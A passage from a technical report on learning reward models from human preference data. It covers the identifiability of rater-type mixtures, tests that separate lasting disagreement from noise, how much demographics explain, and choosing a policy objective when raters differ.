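Developers can also keep using pairs and link several labels to each rater. With enough of them, it's possible to recover one person's weights without any assumption about the population. Chidambaram and colleagues put the feature differences from a rater's $m$ comparisons into the rows of a matrix $U$. If $p_j$ is the probability that the rater prefers the first response in comparison $j$, then

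$$(U\beta)_j=\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j},\qquad j=1,\dots,m$$

These equations have a unique solution if $U$ has full column rank, meaning that the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space. This requires at least as many comparisons per rater as there are features, which is 4,096 for LoRe's embeddings. In practice it would take even more, because the equations use probabilities and each label is only a single yes or no. Shared-basis methods need fewer comparisons per rater because they fit only a few weights for each one.

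Recovering the distribution of tastes takes much less. Suppose each rater compares two pairs, with feature differences $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, and the two answers are independent given the rater's weights. The probability of choosing the first response both times is

$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[1+t_1+t_2+t_1t_2\big],\qquad t_j=\tanh\!\big(\tfrac12\beta^\top\Delta_j\big)$$

Reversing $\beta$ changes the signs of $t_1$ and $t_2$ but not of their product, so the last term identifies the part of the distribution that single labels cannot. In the population with weights of +2 and −2 on length, 39.5% of raters would choose the longer answer both when comparing short with medium and when comparing medium with long, compared with 25% of indifferent raters. Under the theorem's other conditions, two linked pairs per rater determine every moment of the weights, and therefore the whole distribution.

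Three-way choices are therefore necessary only if each rater answers once. A developer who already collects several pairs from each rater can get similar information by recording which rater judged each pair. Three-way choices can mislead if two responses are nearly identical, because a rater's passing impression of one will affect the other and look like a difference in taste. With pairs linked by rater, the risk is instead that a rater's mood affects a whole session.

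### When there are only a few types

Pairs are more informative if the analyst knows there are only two types. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that, with at least five options, anonymous pairs determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models for almost all reward values. Five options give ten win rates, and the model has nine unknowns: four reward differences for each type and one share. Four options are too few because they give six win rates for seven unknowns.

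Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Zhang and colleagues turn the equations into polynomials and show that if one suitable numerical example has a unique solution, then almost every example does. Solutions that differ only in the names of the types count as the same. They found such an example with computer algebra. For three-way choices, the same method works with four options.

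Types with exactly opposite rewards are among the exceptions. Because recovery fails only in exceptional cases, the claim by Chidambaram and colleagues that pairs are fundamentally insufficient is too strong for a population of two types, although it holds for continuous tastes. The exceptions still matter in practice. Choice probabilities change smoothly with rewards, so two nearly opposite types may take an enormous dataset to identify, even though they are identifiable in principle. Zhang and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two types.

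Complete rankings contain more information than pairwise comparisons. In the Plackett–Luce model, a rater picks the best option by the softmax rule, then the best of those left, and so on. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that some mixtures of $K$ types cannot be distinguished with $2K-1$ or fewer options. Two types are always identifiable with four or more options. If exceptions are allowed, six options are enough for two types, eight options for six types, and ten options for 24 types.

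The paper uses these results to question an earlier study that fitted four voting blocs to an Irish election with five candidates. With seven or fewer candidates, four types can produce the same distribution of rankings as four different types, and the more lenient theorem requires at least six candidates. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well, although the paper doesn't construct one.

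*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) extends the analysis to raters who only pick their favourite from a small set. To rule out every exception for $K$ types, some sets must contain at least $2K$ options. Choices from sets of two, three and four are enough for two types, but with four types, raters would have to read at least eight chatbot responses for some choices.

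A pair of populations like those in their proof shows why three isn't always enough. One option varies in value, and all the others are worth zero to everyone:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| 74% of raters value the option at | 0 | +0.69 |
| 26% of raters value it at | +1.39 | −0.69 |
| It wins against one other option | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| It wins against two others | 42.1% | 42.1% |
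| It wins against three others | 33.5% | 33.2% |

A quarter of the raters in population B dislike the option and nobody in population A does, yet the two populations differ only when choosing among four options. Detecting that small difference reliably would take about 175,000 four-way choices. The theorem of Fox and colleagues avoids such cases because it lets the features vary. If the option's effect were halved, the populations' pairwise choices would differ too, but by only 0.3 percentage points.

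The table below compares the designs, assuming that the choice model is correct and the data are unlimited:

| Data from each rater | What they can reveal | What they can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One pairwise label | Average weights, if features vary continuously; two types that aren't exceptions, with five or more options | How many raters belong to groups with opposite tastes |
| One choice among three | The distribution of weights, if features vary continuously | Which rater has which weights |
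| One ranking of three | Which options the same people tend to like, under the probit model | Which rater has which tastes |
| Two linked pairwise labels | The distribution of weights, if features vary continuously and the answers are independent given the weights | Most individual raters' weights |
| Many linked labels, covering every feature | Each rater's own weights | Tastes that the features leave out |

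## Testing whether disagreement reflects different people or noise

When raters split evenly between two chatbot answers, anonymous labels don't show why. Half the raters may always prefer the first answer and half the second. Every rater may be unsure and might choose differently tomorrow. Or most raters may find the answers equally good and pick one only because the interface requires a choice. A developer might offer both styles in the first case, collect more labels in the second and record a tie in the third.

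### What an even split leaves open

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* describes each comparison by three quantities. Score a rater's response as +1 for answer $a$, −1 for answer $b$ and 0 for no preference, which covers ties, refusals and answers the rater can't compare. Let $m(z)$ be the average response of a rater of type $z$. Then

$$\mu=\mathbb{E}[m(z)],\qquad \tau=\mathrm{Var}[m(z)],\qquad \alpha=P(\text{no preference})$$

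The mean $\mu$ measures which answer the population favours, and $\tau$ measures persistent disagreement. $\tau$ is 0 if everybody answers by tossing a coin, and 1 if the population is evenly divided and each person always gives the same answer.

The paper assumes that raters with no preference choose at random when the interface requires a choice. The share of labels for $a$ is then $(1+\mu)/2$, which reveals $\mu$ and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy

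$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

These limits exist because a type that has no preference 30% of the time can't have an average response above 0.7 or below −0.7. The paper constructs a population for every combination within these limits. An even split is therefore compatible with any $\tau$ and $\alpha$ that add up to at most 1. Even if 70% of labels favour $a$, $\tau$ could be anything from 0 to 0.84.

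### Asking the same person twice

Suppose a rater answers the same question on two occasions, giving $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. If the answers are independent once we know the rater's type, the average of their product for type $z$ is $m(z)^2$. Averaging over types gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=\mathbb{E}[m(z)^2]-\mu^2=\tau$$

The covariance between repeated answers is therefore exactly the persistent disagreement. The same result holds in terms of how often labels conflict. Two labels differ with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$ if they come from different people, and $(1-\mu^2-\tau)/2$ if they come from the same person, so

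$$P(\text{different people disagree})-P(\text{same person disagrees})=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

If different people disagree 40% of the time and the same person contradicts themselves 15% of the time, $\tau$ is $2\times(0.40-0.15)=0.5$. The 40% rate also implies that labels split about 72 to 28, which limits $\tau$ to 0.8. About five-eighths of the variance in the labels therefore comes from lasting differences between people. $\alpha$ can be at most 0.3, because more coin-tossing would make people contradict themselves more than 15% of the time.

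A developer can measure $\alpha$ directly by letting raters say that they have no preference. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses as an example a study that did this with 303 students in Vienna, who compared universities for an exchange programme. Between Milan and Barcelona, 104 students chose Milan, 132 chose Barcelona and 67 (22%) had no preference. Between London and Stockholm, only 6% had no preference. These answers give $\mu$ and $\alpha$ for each pair of universities, but they don't show how many students would have changed their minds a week later.

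*What Does Disagreement Mean?* runs its experiments on synthetic data built from the constructions in its proofs. The task was to decide whether each comparison called for removing noise, personalising or asking a further question. A rule that used only anonymous labels stayed near chance. The rule could not identify comparisons with many non-preferences when given only repeats, or lasting disagreement when given only an abstain option. With both, it recovered all three decisions reliably. These results confirm the algebra but don't test whether real raters behave as the model assumes.

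The most doubtful assumption is that repeated answers are independent given the rater's type. Raters may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, or a mood may last a whole session and affect both answers. Either would make $\tau$ look too large. Waiting several days before repeating a question should help with both.

The order of the answers on the screen also affects $\tau$. A rater who has no preference and always clicks the left-hand answer will look consistent if they see the same order twice. If the second showing always reverses the order, this rater will contradict themselves every time, and $\tau$ will come out too low. Drawing the order at random each time avoids both errors.

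### What repeated labels show about real raters

Few preference datasets contain deliberate repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small set in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% (17 of 29) of those where they had first called an answer only slightly better. If all the changes were reversals, $\tau$ could average at most 0.36, since labels from two randomly chosen people differ at most half the time. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but these results suggest that a substantial part of the disagreement over chatbot answers would not persist if the same people were asked again.

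Raters were much steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they scored pairs again, after a substantial delay and in reverse order, every score was within one point of the original. Random scores would be that close only about half the time. Agreement between raters on similarity of meaning was modest, at 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. People therefore seem to have stable but different ideas of what counts as similar. This doesn't contradict the other result, because judging similarity is a different task from stating a preference.

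In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats in existing data. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They also studied PluriHarms, in which people score how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 17% of score pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

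They then classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% to "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real preference to report, and 32% to preferences that the rater constructed on the spot. Every case was already inconsistent, so these percentages don't estimate how many labels overall lack a real preference. The classification also relied on the content of the exchange. For example, an unstable score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude because there is little in a greeting to have a preference about.

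Inconsistent raters also tended to score prompts as less harmful. The more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. But someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of this pattern. Filtering could also remove people who really are more tolerant, so a developer should check how a filter changes the range of views before using it.

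### Why raters disagree

The researchers behind *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) read the disputed comparisons themselves. They used two datasets with several labels per comparison, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and counted a comparison as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. This covered 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They developed a list of ten causes from 100 examples in each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 more from each. A comparison could have several causes. The table gives the percentage of diverging comparisons for some of them:

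| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Formatting | 20 | 32 |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20 | 22 |
| Taste in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Technical depth | 10 | 10 |
| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than raters' mistakes. Their evidence doesn't establish that the tastes are individual, because no rater in their data judged the same comparison twice. Two raters might disagree because one response is much longer, but a single rater could also want detail one day and brevity the next. Their stronger evidence is that in 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, raters significantly preferred opposite responses. Slight preferences were the unreliable ones in the small repeat study, so strong opposing preferences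 are more likely to hold when raters are asked again.

They also trained reward models that output a distribution of rewards. These were better than standard reward models at identifying which comparisons would divide raters. This shows that disagreement is partly predictable from the text, but noise can be predictable too, because raters will label two almost equally good answers inconsistently even if they all have the same reward function.

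Even when disagreement lasts, its cause matters. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can apply their readings consistently, so $\tau$ will be high even if they would want the same answers for themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks can't detect this, and recommend interviews or statistical tests of whether groups interpret a question differently. Differing interpretations would call for clearer instructions, not personalisation. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement among annotators, likewise separates the source of disagreement (the data, the task or the annotator) from whether the variation is systematic or random.

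### When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit

Without repeats or rater identities, an analyst can still test whether one Bradley–Terry model fits the win rates. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, studied how large a departure from the model must be for such a test to detect it. With $n$ options and $k$ comparisons of every pair, the smallest detectable departure scales as $1/\sqrt{nk}$, so a few comparisons per pair can be enough if there are many options.

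Each option has to be part of a cycle of comparisons, though. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops tests mainly for data that record how much better one option is, such as the margin in a sports match. The tests check whether the average margins are consistent around a cycle. If $a$ beats $b$ by 3 points and $b$ beats $c$ by 2, then $a$ should beat $c$ by 5. If the comparisons contain no cycles, the test statistic is always zero. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so any win rate fits perfectly and lack of fit can't be tested.

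A misfit doesn't show that there are several types either. Singh and Davidov found cycles in National Basketball Association results, which involve no raters. Makur and Singh mention home advantage as another reason the model can fail, and the order in which raters see two answers could have a similar effect.

The curve that converts reward differences into probabilities may also be wrong. Cattelan describes the normal curve as the main alternative to the logistic one. Suppose $a$ is worth 2 units more than $b$, which is worth 2 units more than $c$, and everyone picks at random 10% of the time. Then $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$ in 84% of comparisons. From these win rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that $a$ beats $c$ in 97% of comparisons, but the true figure is 93%. The win rates would be the same if 10% of raters always picked at random and the others never did. The model's prediction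 is wrong in both populations, but only the second has different types of rater. Repeated labels would distinguish the two populations, since $\tau$ for $a$ against $b$ is 0 in the first and about 0.05 in the second.

### Cycles and other intransitive choices

For any curve, a single reward function implies that if most people choose $a$ over $b$ and most choose $b$ over $c$, then $a$ beats $c$ at least as often as $a$ beats $b$ and at least as often as $b$ beats $c$. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) applied this rule to an experiment in which 31 people chose between every pair of 17 snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's beat fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat beat fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Of the 680 sets of three snacks, 42% broke the rule. With 31 people, a win rate can easily be off by nine percentage points, so some of these violations are probably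 due to chance.

Different tastes could explain the snack data if some people prefer chocolate and others prefer fruit. But another explanation is that KitKat and fruit snacks are harder to compare than two chocolate snacks, which would make choices between them more random. Si works out which win rates each explanation allows. For three options, a mixed population in which each person follows the rule can produce any win rates that satisfy

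$$1\le P(a\succ b)+P(b\succ c)+P(c\succ a)\le 2$$

If $a$ beats $b$ 90% of the time, $b$ beats $c$ 90% of the time and $c$ beats $a$ 40% of the time, the three rates sum to 2.2. Different tastes alone can't explain a sum above 2. The snack data met the corresponding conditions for every set of three, four and five. Difficulty alone failed to explain 4% of the sets of three and 26% of the sets of five, even though it allows a wider range of win rates. Different tastes are therefore the better explanation here, but a combination of the two remains possible.

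### One type or several

Panel data allow a more direct test. An analyst can fit a one-type model and a two-type model, then compare their likelihoods. The usual chi-squared threshold doesn't apply, because the theory behind it requires the parameters to have definite values under the hypothesis being tested. If there is really only one type, the two-type model can match it by setting the second type's share to zero, whatever that type's rewards, or by giving both types the same rewards, whatever their shares.

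One solution is to simulate many panels from the fitted one-type model, fit both models to each, and see how often the second type improves the likelihood as much as it did in the real data. This still assumes that the one-type model has the right curve. If several raters judged each comparison, the analyst can avoid that assumption by shuffling the labels among the raters of each comparison. Shuffling leaves every win rate unchanged but removes any lasting differences between raters. If the two-type model improves the fit much more on the real panel than on the shuffled ones, the raters aren't interchangeable, though they may differ in how careful they are rather than in what they want.

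Si's paper tests for differences in taste that can't be explained by differences in care. In a separate task, the same 31 people compared each of the 17 snacks with a fixed chocolate bar ten times. The hypothesis was that for each snack everybody leans the same way, although some may lean more strongly or answer more consistently. Si calculated how much worse the model fit the data under this restriction, using whichever of the $2^{17}$ patterns of shared tastes fit best. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 3363.02. Its exact distribution is a complicated mixture of chi-squared distributions, so Si used a cautious threshold from a chi-squared distribution with 527 degrees of freedom, one for each pairing of a person with a snack. The 5% threshold is about 580, and the test rejects shared tastes with $p<0.001$.

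The individual answers make the result easy to believe. Nine people chose fruit snacks over the chocolate bar all ten times and rejected M&M's all ten times, while six did the opposite. Some may have remembered their earlier answers, but that wouldn't explain why their first answers differed. The test shows that at least two kinds of taste exist, but it doesn't show how many. People may also have less settled views about chatbot answers than about familiar snacks.

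Held-out prediction can also test for lasting differences between raters. If adding a rater's own reward weights improves predictions of their held-out labels, and shuffling the raters removes the improvement, the weights reflect something about that person. A failure to improve, like the one Eldagla and colleagues found, is harder to interpret because the features may have missed real differences.

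### Which tests to run first

Developers should start with repeated questions because these require neither a reward model nor an assumption about the curve. The identity for $\tau$ also holds for averages over many comparisons, so a developer doesn't need hundreds of repeats of any one question. With 1,000 comparisons, each labeled twice by one rater and once by another, the standard error of the average $\tau$ would be about 0.04 at the disagreement rates in the earlier example. It would be larger if a few raters supplied most of the labels.

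| Order | Test | Data needed | What it can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeated questions | Two labels from one rater, days apart, and one from another rater | Disagreement is all noise |
| 2 | A "no preference" option | A random group of raters who may abstain on the same comparisons | Everyone has a preference |
| 3 | Shuffled raters | Several raters who each judged many of the same comparisons | Raters are interchangeable |
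| 4 | One type against two, with held-out labels | A panel with dozens of labels per rater | One reward function predicts as well as two |

If $\tau$ is close to zero, the developer can stop after the second test and spend the remaining budget on more labels or better questions. If $\tau$ is large, the developer should interview raters who consistently disagree before running the fourth test. If those raters read the instructions differently, it makes sense to rewrite the instructions and repeat the first test before fitting any types.

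A developer who can't contact the raters again can still run the third and fourth tests if the existing labels are linked to individual raters and those raters judged the same comparisons. If the labels are anonymous, only the goodness-of-fit and transitivity checks are possible, and they require at least three responses to the same prompt, with every pair compared many times.

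## How much of the disagreement rater demographics explain

Many datasets record each rater's age, gender, education and country, and a few record politics. If these attributes were good proxies for types, the types would no longer be unobserved, and a developer who found lasting disagreement could fit one reward function to each demographic group.

### Group differences in ratings of chatbots

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence for group differences. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider from 1 to 100. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with its overall rank, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this movement is probably noise, because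 even random samples of 100 participants gave unstable rankings. Participants also chose their own topics, so two groups may have rated the same model on different tasks.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, their choice suited the American sample as a whole at least as well as a representative group's choice did, but it left non-white participants worse off.

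For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 Americans to judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, so the raters did not differ in the topics they saw. They kept the 104 raters whose work was reliable. White raters agreed with one another most on two measures of agreement, and Latine raters on a third. However, each racial group had only 13 to 25 members, so a few unusual people could change these results. A companion set contains 990 conversations rated by people in the United States and India.

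Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, estimated how large such differences are in eight safety datasets, including PRISM and the larger DICES set. They modelled rater $i$'s rating of item $j$ as

$$H_{ij}=\beta_0+u_i+v_j+\epsilon_{ij}$$

where $u_i$ is the rater's general severity, $v_j$ is how unsafe the item seems to people in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. They then added age, gender and (where available) ethnicity, and measured how much the variance of $u_i$ fell. It fell by 7.4% in DICES, 2.7% in PRISM and about 5% on average. Cultural zones, which group countries with similar values, reduced it by about 5% on average too. Each addition significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets.

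These group differences are real, but they leave about 95% of the variation in severity unexplained. Severity is also the wrong quantity for most reward models, because a rater who scores every response ten points lower than another rater still ranks every pair of responses the same way.

Differences on particular items matter more. Saakyan and colleagues looked for items that a majority in exactly one of four broad cultural groups would probably call unsafe, and found that about 10% qualified in most datasets. One comment attacking the Catholic Church received 0 out of 8 "unsafe" votes in one group and 5 out of 5 in another. But the criterion is lenient, since two "unsafe" votes out of three in one group and none out of three in another would be enough. Under a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 3%.

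### Similar countries, varied people

Standard datasets may understate group differences because the responses are too alike for raters to reveal different preferences. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that when models generated four responses in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model for four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which now has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

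In a separate survey, 15,000 people in the same countries chose between responses designed to differ in values. Preferences varied widely within each country but had similar distributions across countries, so country seems to be a poor stand-in for type on these prompts. The prompts covered everyday uses such as travel and writing, so the result doesn't contradict the differences between cultural zones in safety ratings. It suggests that a group difference on one subject may not carry over to another.

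Some of the variation within countries is noise. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned the values in question, and the main analysis dropped any prompt where the participant chose the model's default response. Americans did so 61% of the time, which left five or six answers per person. With so few answers, even people with identical tastes would get somewhat different scores. The similarity between countries is more reliable because it comes from 3,000 people in each country.

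### Why group averages predict individuals poorly

Suppose a population has two equal groups, and members of one prefer an option 60% of the time while members of the other prefer it 40% of the time. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference is about nine times its standard error, so the groups clearly differ. But a developer who uses someone's group to guess their preference will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% without knowing the group.

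The share of variance is smaller still. A label that is 1 or 0 with equal probability has variance 0.25. The group averages are 0.1 above and below the overall average, so their variance is $0.1^2=0.01$, and the group explains

$$\frac{0.01}{0.25}=4\%$$

of the variance in labels. More raters would make the two averages more precise without changing this percentage.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups, such as assuming that a group's average describes its members. These conclusions can even get the direction of a relationship backwards. Suppose countries with older populations prefer formal answers for historical reasons, while within every country older people prefer informal ones. A developer who saw only national averages would wrongly give older users formal answers.

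Measured shares of variance are close to the 4% in the example. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), no single demographic attribute explained more than 1.7% of the variation in raters' labels on the same item in DICES, 2.6% in a set of Reddit comments, or 6.2% in D3CODE, a set of posts rated for offensiveness in 21 countries. Surveys of general attitudes give similar figures. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) predicted people's answers to 42 questions in the European Social Survey from their age, gender, education, income and left–right politics. The median correlation within countries was 0.21, which corresponds to about 4% of the variance.

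Wang and colleagues also found that two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. A gap this small can reflect a much larger difference between the groups' rates. With two groups of equal size, the gap in agreement is the square of the difference between their rates, so a gap of 3.1 points would arise if the rates differed by about 18 points.

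A low share of variance doesn't prove that demographics are poor stand-ins for types, because the total includes noise that no attribute could explain. The 60/40 example fits two very different populations:

| | Everyone answers at random, at their group's rate | Everyone always gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in labels that the group explains | 4% | 4% |
| Lasting differences that the group explains | 100% | 4% |
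| Best accuracy from knowing the group | 60% | 60% |
| Best accuracy from knowing the person | 60% | 100% |

In the population on the left, group and type are the same thing. On the right, both groups contain both types, in different proportions. To tell these cases apart, we need to know whether a person's past answers predict their new ones better than their group does.

### Attributes against rater identity

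Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether groups add anything to individual records. They used 111,780 labels from 5,002 Americans, who judged whether online comments were toxic. The basic model had a shared text encoder and a separate output layer for each rater. A second version added a layer shared by everyone in the rater's demographic group, and a control version assigned raters to groups at random. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the toxic and non-toxic labels:

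| Raters | Individual layers only | With real groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 35–44 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 65.2 |

No difference was statistically significant. Without the random groups, the one-point gain for the youngest raters might have looked like an effect of age. The experiment shows that demographics add little once a model has about 17 labels from each person, but they may still help when those labels are missing.

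Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) later addressed that question in *Beyond Demographics* by training a language model on 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters. The labels came from five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Along with the text, the model received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

When raters the model had seen in training judged new texts, their demographic attributes improved predictions slightly and their identification numbers improved them much more. Supplying both was no better than supplying the number alone. Neither helped noticeably for new raters. The number can't help with a rater the model has never seen, but attributes should have helped if the model had learned how groups differ.

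The researchers then divided the familiar raters by how common their profiles were. Attributes helped mainly with raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique, and gave no consistent gain for raters with common profiles. The model had apparently used rare profiles to identify individual raters. A developer who tests only on familiar raters could easily think the model had learned about groups instead.

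These results are evidence against the left-hand population in the table, because a rater's own history contains information that their group doesn't. But some of that information may be about how the rater uses the rating scale. A model can learn that one rater rarely gives a 5 without learning which of two responses that rater prefers. Eldagla and colleagues found that even personal reward weights hardly improved predictions on the comparisons in Community Alignment. The advantage of identity over demographics may therefore be smaller for comparisons than for ratings.

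The failure on new raters could also be due to the small number of people in the safety dataset. It has 36,050 labels but only 104 raters, and the number of raters limits what a model can learn about groups. Small effects of four attributes would be hard to estimate from so few people. Results elsewhere are also mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse.

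### Prompting a model with a demographic profile

Some developers avoid recruiting varied raters by asking a language model to answer according to a demographic profile, such as a 40-year-old woman with a college degree. Wang and colleagues tested this with nine models and three datasets. Balanced accuracy, which gives offensive and inoffensive labels equal weight, was 58.7% without a profile, 58.9% with one, and 58.8% when the model was asked to reason about the profile first.

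Profiles seemed to help much more in predicting the population's average verdict on each post. The mean squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.132, or to 0.128 with reasoning. Wang and colleagues explain that averaging over $n$ raters shrinks the variance of individual noise from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/n$, which makes a small group effect easier to see.

Part of the gain from adding rater profiles may come from varying the input at all, rather than from the information in the profiles. Without profiles, the model receives the same input for every rater of a post, so it predicts that they will all agree. Any variation in the input, even an irrelevant one, could produce some disagreement and bring the average closer to the truth. Shuffling the profiles among raters, like the random groups in the 2023 experiment, would show how much of the gain depends on giving each rater the right profile.

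In the European Social Survey study, the models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.027 with those of the individuals they were imitating, compared with 0.21 for a simple regression. For one model and prompt, the correlation was negative on 11 of the 42 questions. Demographics contained some information about these people, but the models failed to use most of it. As the title suggests, the models committed the ecological fallacy by relying on assumptions about countries to predict individuals' answers.

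Saakyan and colleagues found that four fairly small models were unreliable at predicting the verdicts of whole groups, which should be easier than predicting those of individuals. On two datasets the models beat a rule that always answers "unsafe", but they didn't beat it consistently on the dataset that covered all four cultural groups. Stronger models may predict group verdicts better, but even a perfect model's predictions for individuals would be limited by the information in their profiles.

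### Where demographics still help

Demographics are useful for predicting type shares. In a mixture model, the analyst can replace the overall share $\alpha_k$ with $\alpha_k(d)$, the share of type $k$ among people with attributes $d$. For a new rater with those attributes, $\alpha_k(d)$ is the starting probability of belonging to type $k$, which the rater's labels then update.

Suppose two types choose an option with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and a new rater belongs to a group in which 60% are the first type. The table shows the probability that the rater is the first type if they keep choosing the option:

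| Labels so far | Starting from 50% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 95% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 99.0% |

Knowing a rater's group is about as informative here as half a label from that rater. It is the only evidence available before the rater has given any labels, and it adds almost nothing after five. This also fits the 2023 experiment, in which group layers added nothing beyond individual records.

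The same shares can correct an unrepresentative panel. Suppose the population consists of two equally large groups, and the first type makes up 60% of one and 40% of the other. If 80% of raters come from the group with the higher share, the first type will make up 56% of the panel but only 50% of the population. Collecting more labels from the same mix of people won't remove this error, but reweighting the groups will. The correction assumes that the raters in each group are typical of it.

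Demographics are also needed to check whether a system neglects a group. The check uses group averages, so it works even when attributes predict individuals poorly. With 100 raters per group, the 60/40 difference is nearly three standard errors. A group with a satisfactory average can still contain a dissatisfied type, so the check can't replace a search for types. Whether a policy should give extra weight to a badly served group is a separate question about the policy's objective.

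### Measuring how much remains unexplained

The most useful study would extend the test with repeated questions, which compares how often two random people disagree ($D_{\text{any}}$) with how often one person contradicts themselves ($D_{\text{self}}$). The extension would add pairs of people with the same demographic profile ($D_{\text{profile}}$). Under the same independence assumption, the share of lasting disagreement that demographics explain is

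$$\frac{D_{\text{any}}-D_{\text{profile}}}{D_{\text{any}}-D_{\text{self}}}$$

The earlier example of repeated questions had rates of 40% and 15%. If pairs with matching profiles disagreed 38% of the time, demographics would explain $(40-38)/(40-15) = 2/25$, or 8%. Noise cancels out of this ratio, so it would distinguish the two populations in the earlier table. The ratio also covers every combination of the recorded attributes, whereas Wang and colleagues' percentages cover one attribute at a time.

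About 2,000 raters could each judge the same 50 comparisons, then repeat ten of them a week later. Five attributes with three levels each make 243 profiles, so if raters were spread evenly, there would be about eight per profile and nearly 7,000 pairs of raters with matching profiles. The comparisons should cover both everyday requests and contested subjects, with responses that differ in values, and the analyst should report the ratio separately for each subject.

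The same panel could test prediction using the design in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), which compares predictions from no information about the rater, from demographics, from examples of the rater's own labels, and from a description of their values inferred from those examples. The analyst should test on raters left out of training and include a version with shuffled profiles. If the ratio were near 100%, recording demographics would make unobserved types largely unnecessary. If it stayed near 8%, developers would learn much more from a few labels linked to each rater than from a longer demographic questionnaire.

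## What a policy should optimise when raters have different rewards

A developer who has recovered every type's reward function and knows how common each type is must still choose an objective for the policy, because the types rank responses differently. The developer can maximise the average reward, maximise the reward of the worst-off type (max-min), minimise the largest regret of any type (min-max regret), or train a separate policy for each type. A type's regret is the reward it assigns to its favourite response minus the reward it assigns to the response it gets.

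Each objective can lead to a different choice, as in this example with two groups and three responses:

| | First group (80%) | Second group (20%) | Average reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 10 | 0 | **8.0** | 0 | 5 |
| Response B | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | **5** | 4 |
| Response C | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 3 | **2** |
| A for the first group, B for the second | 10 | 5 | 9.0 | 5 | 0 |

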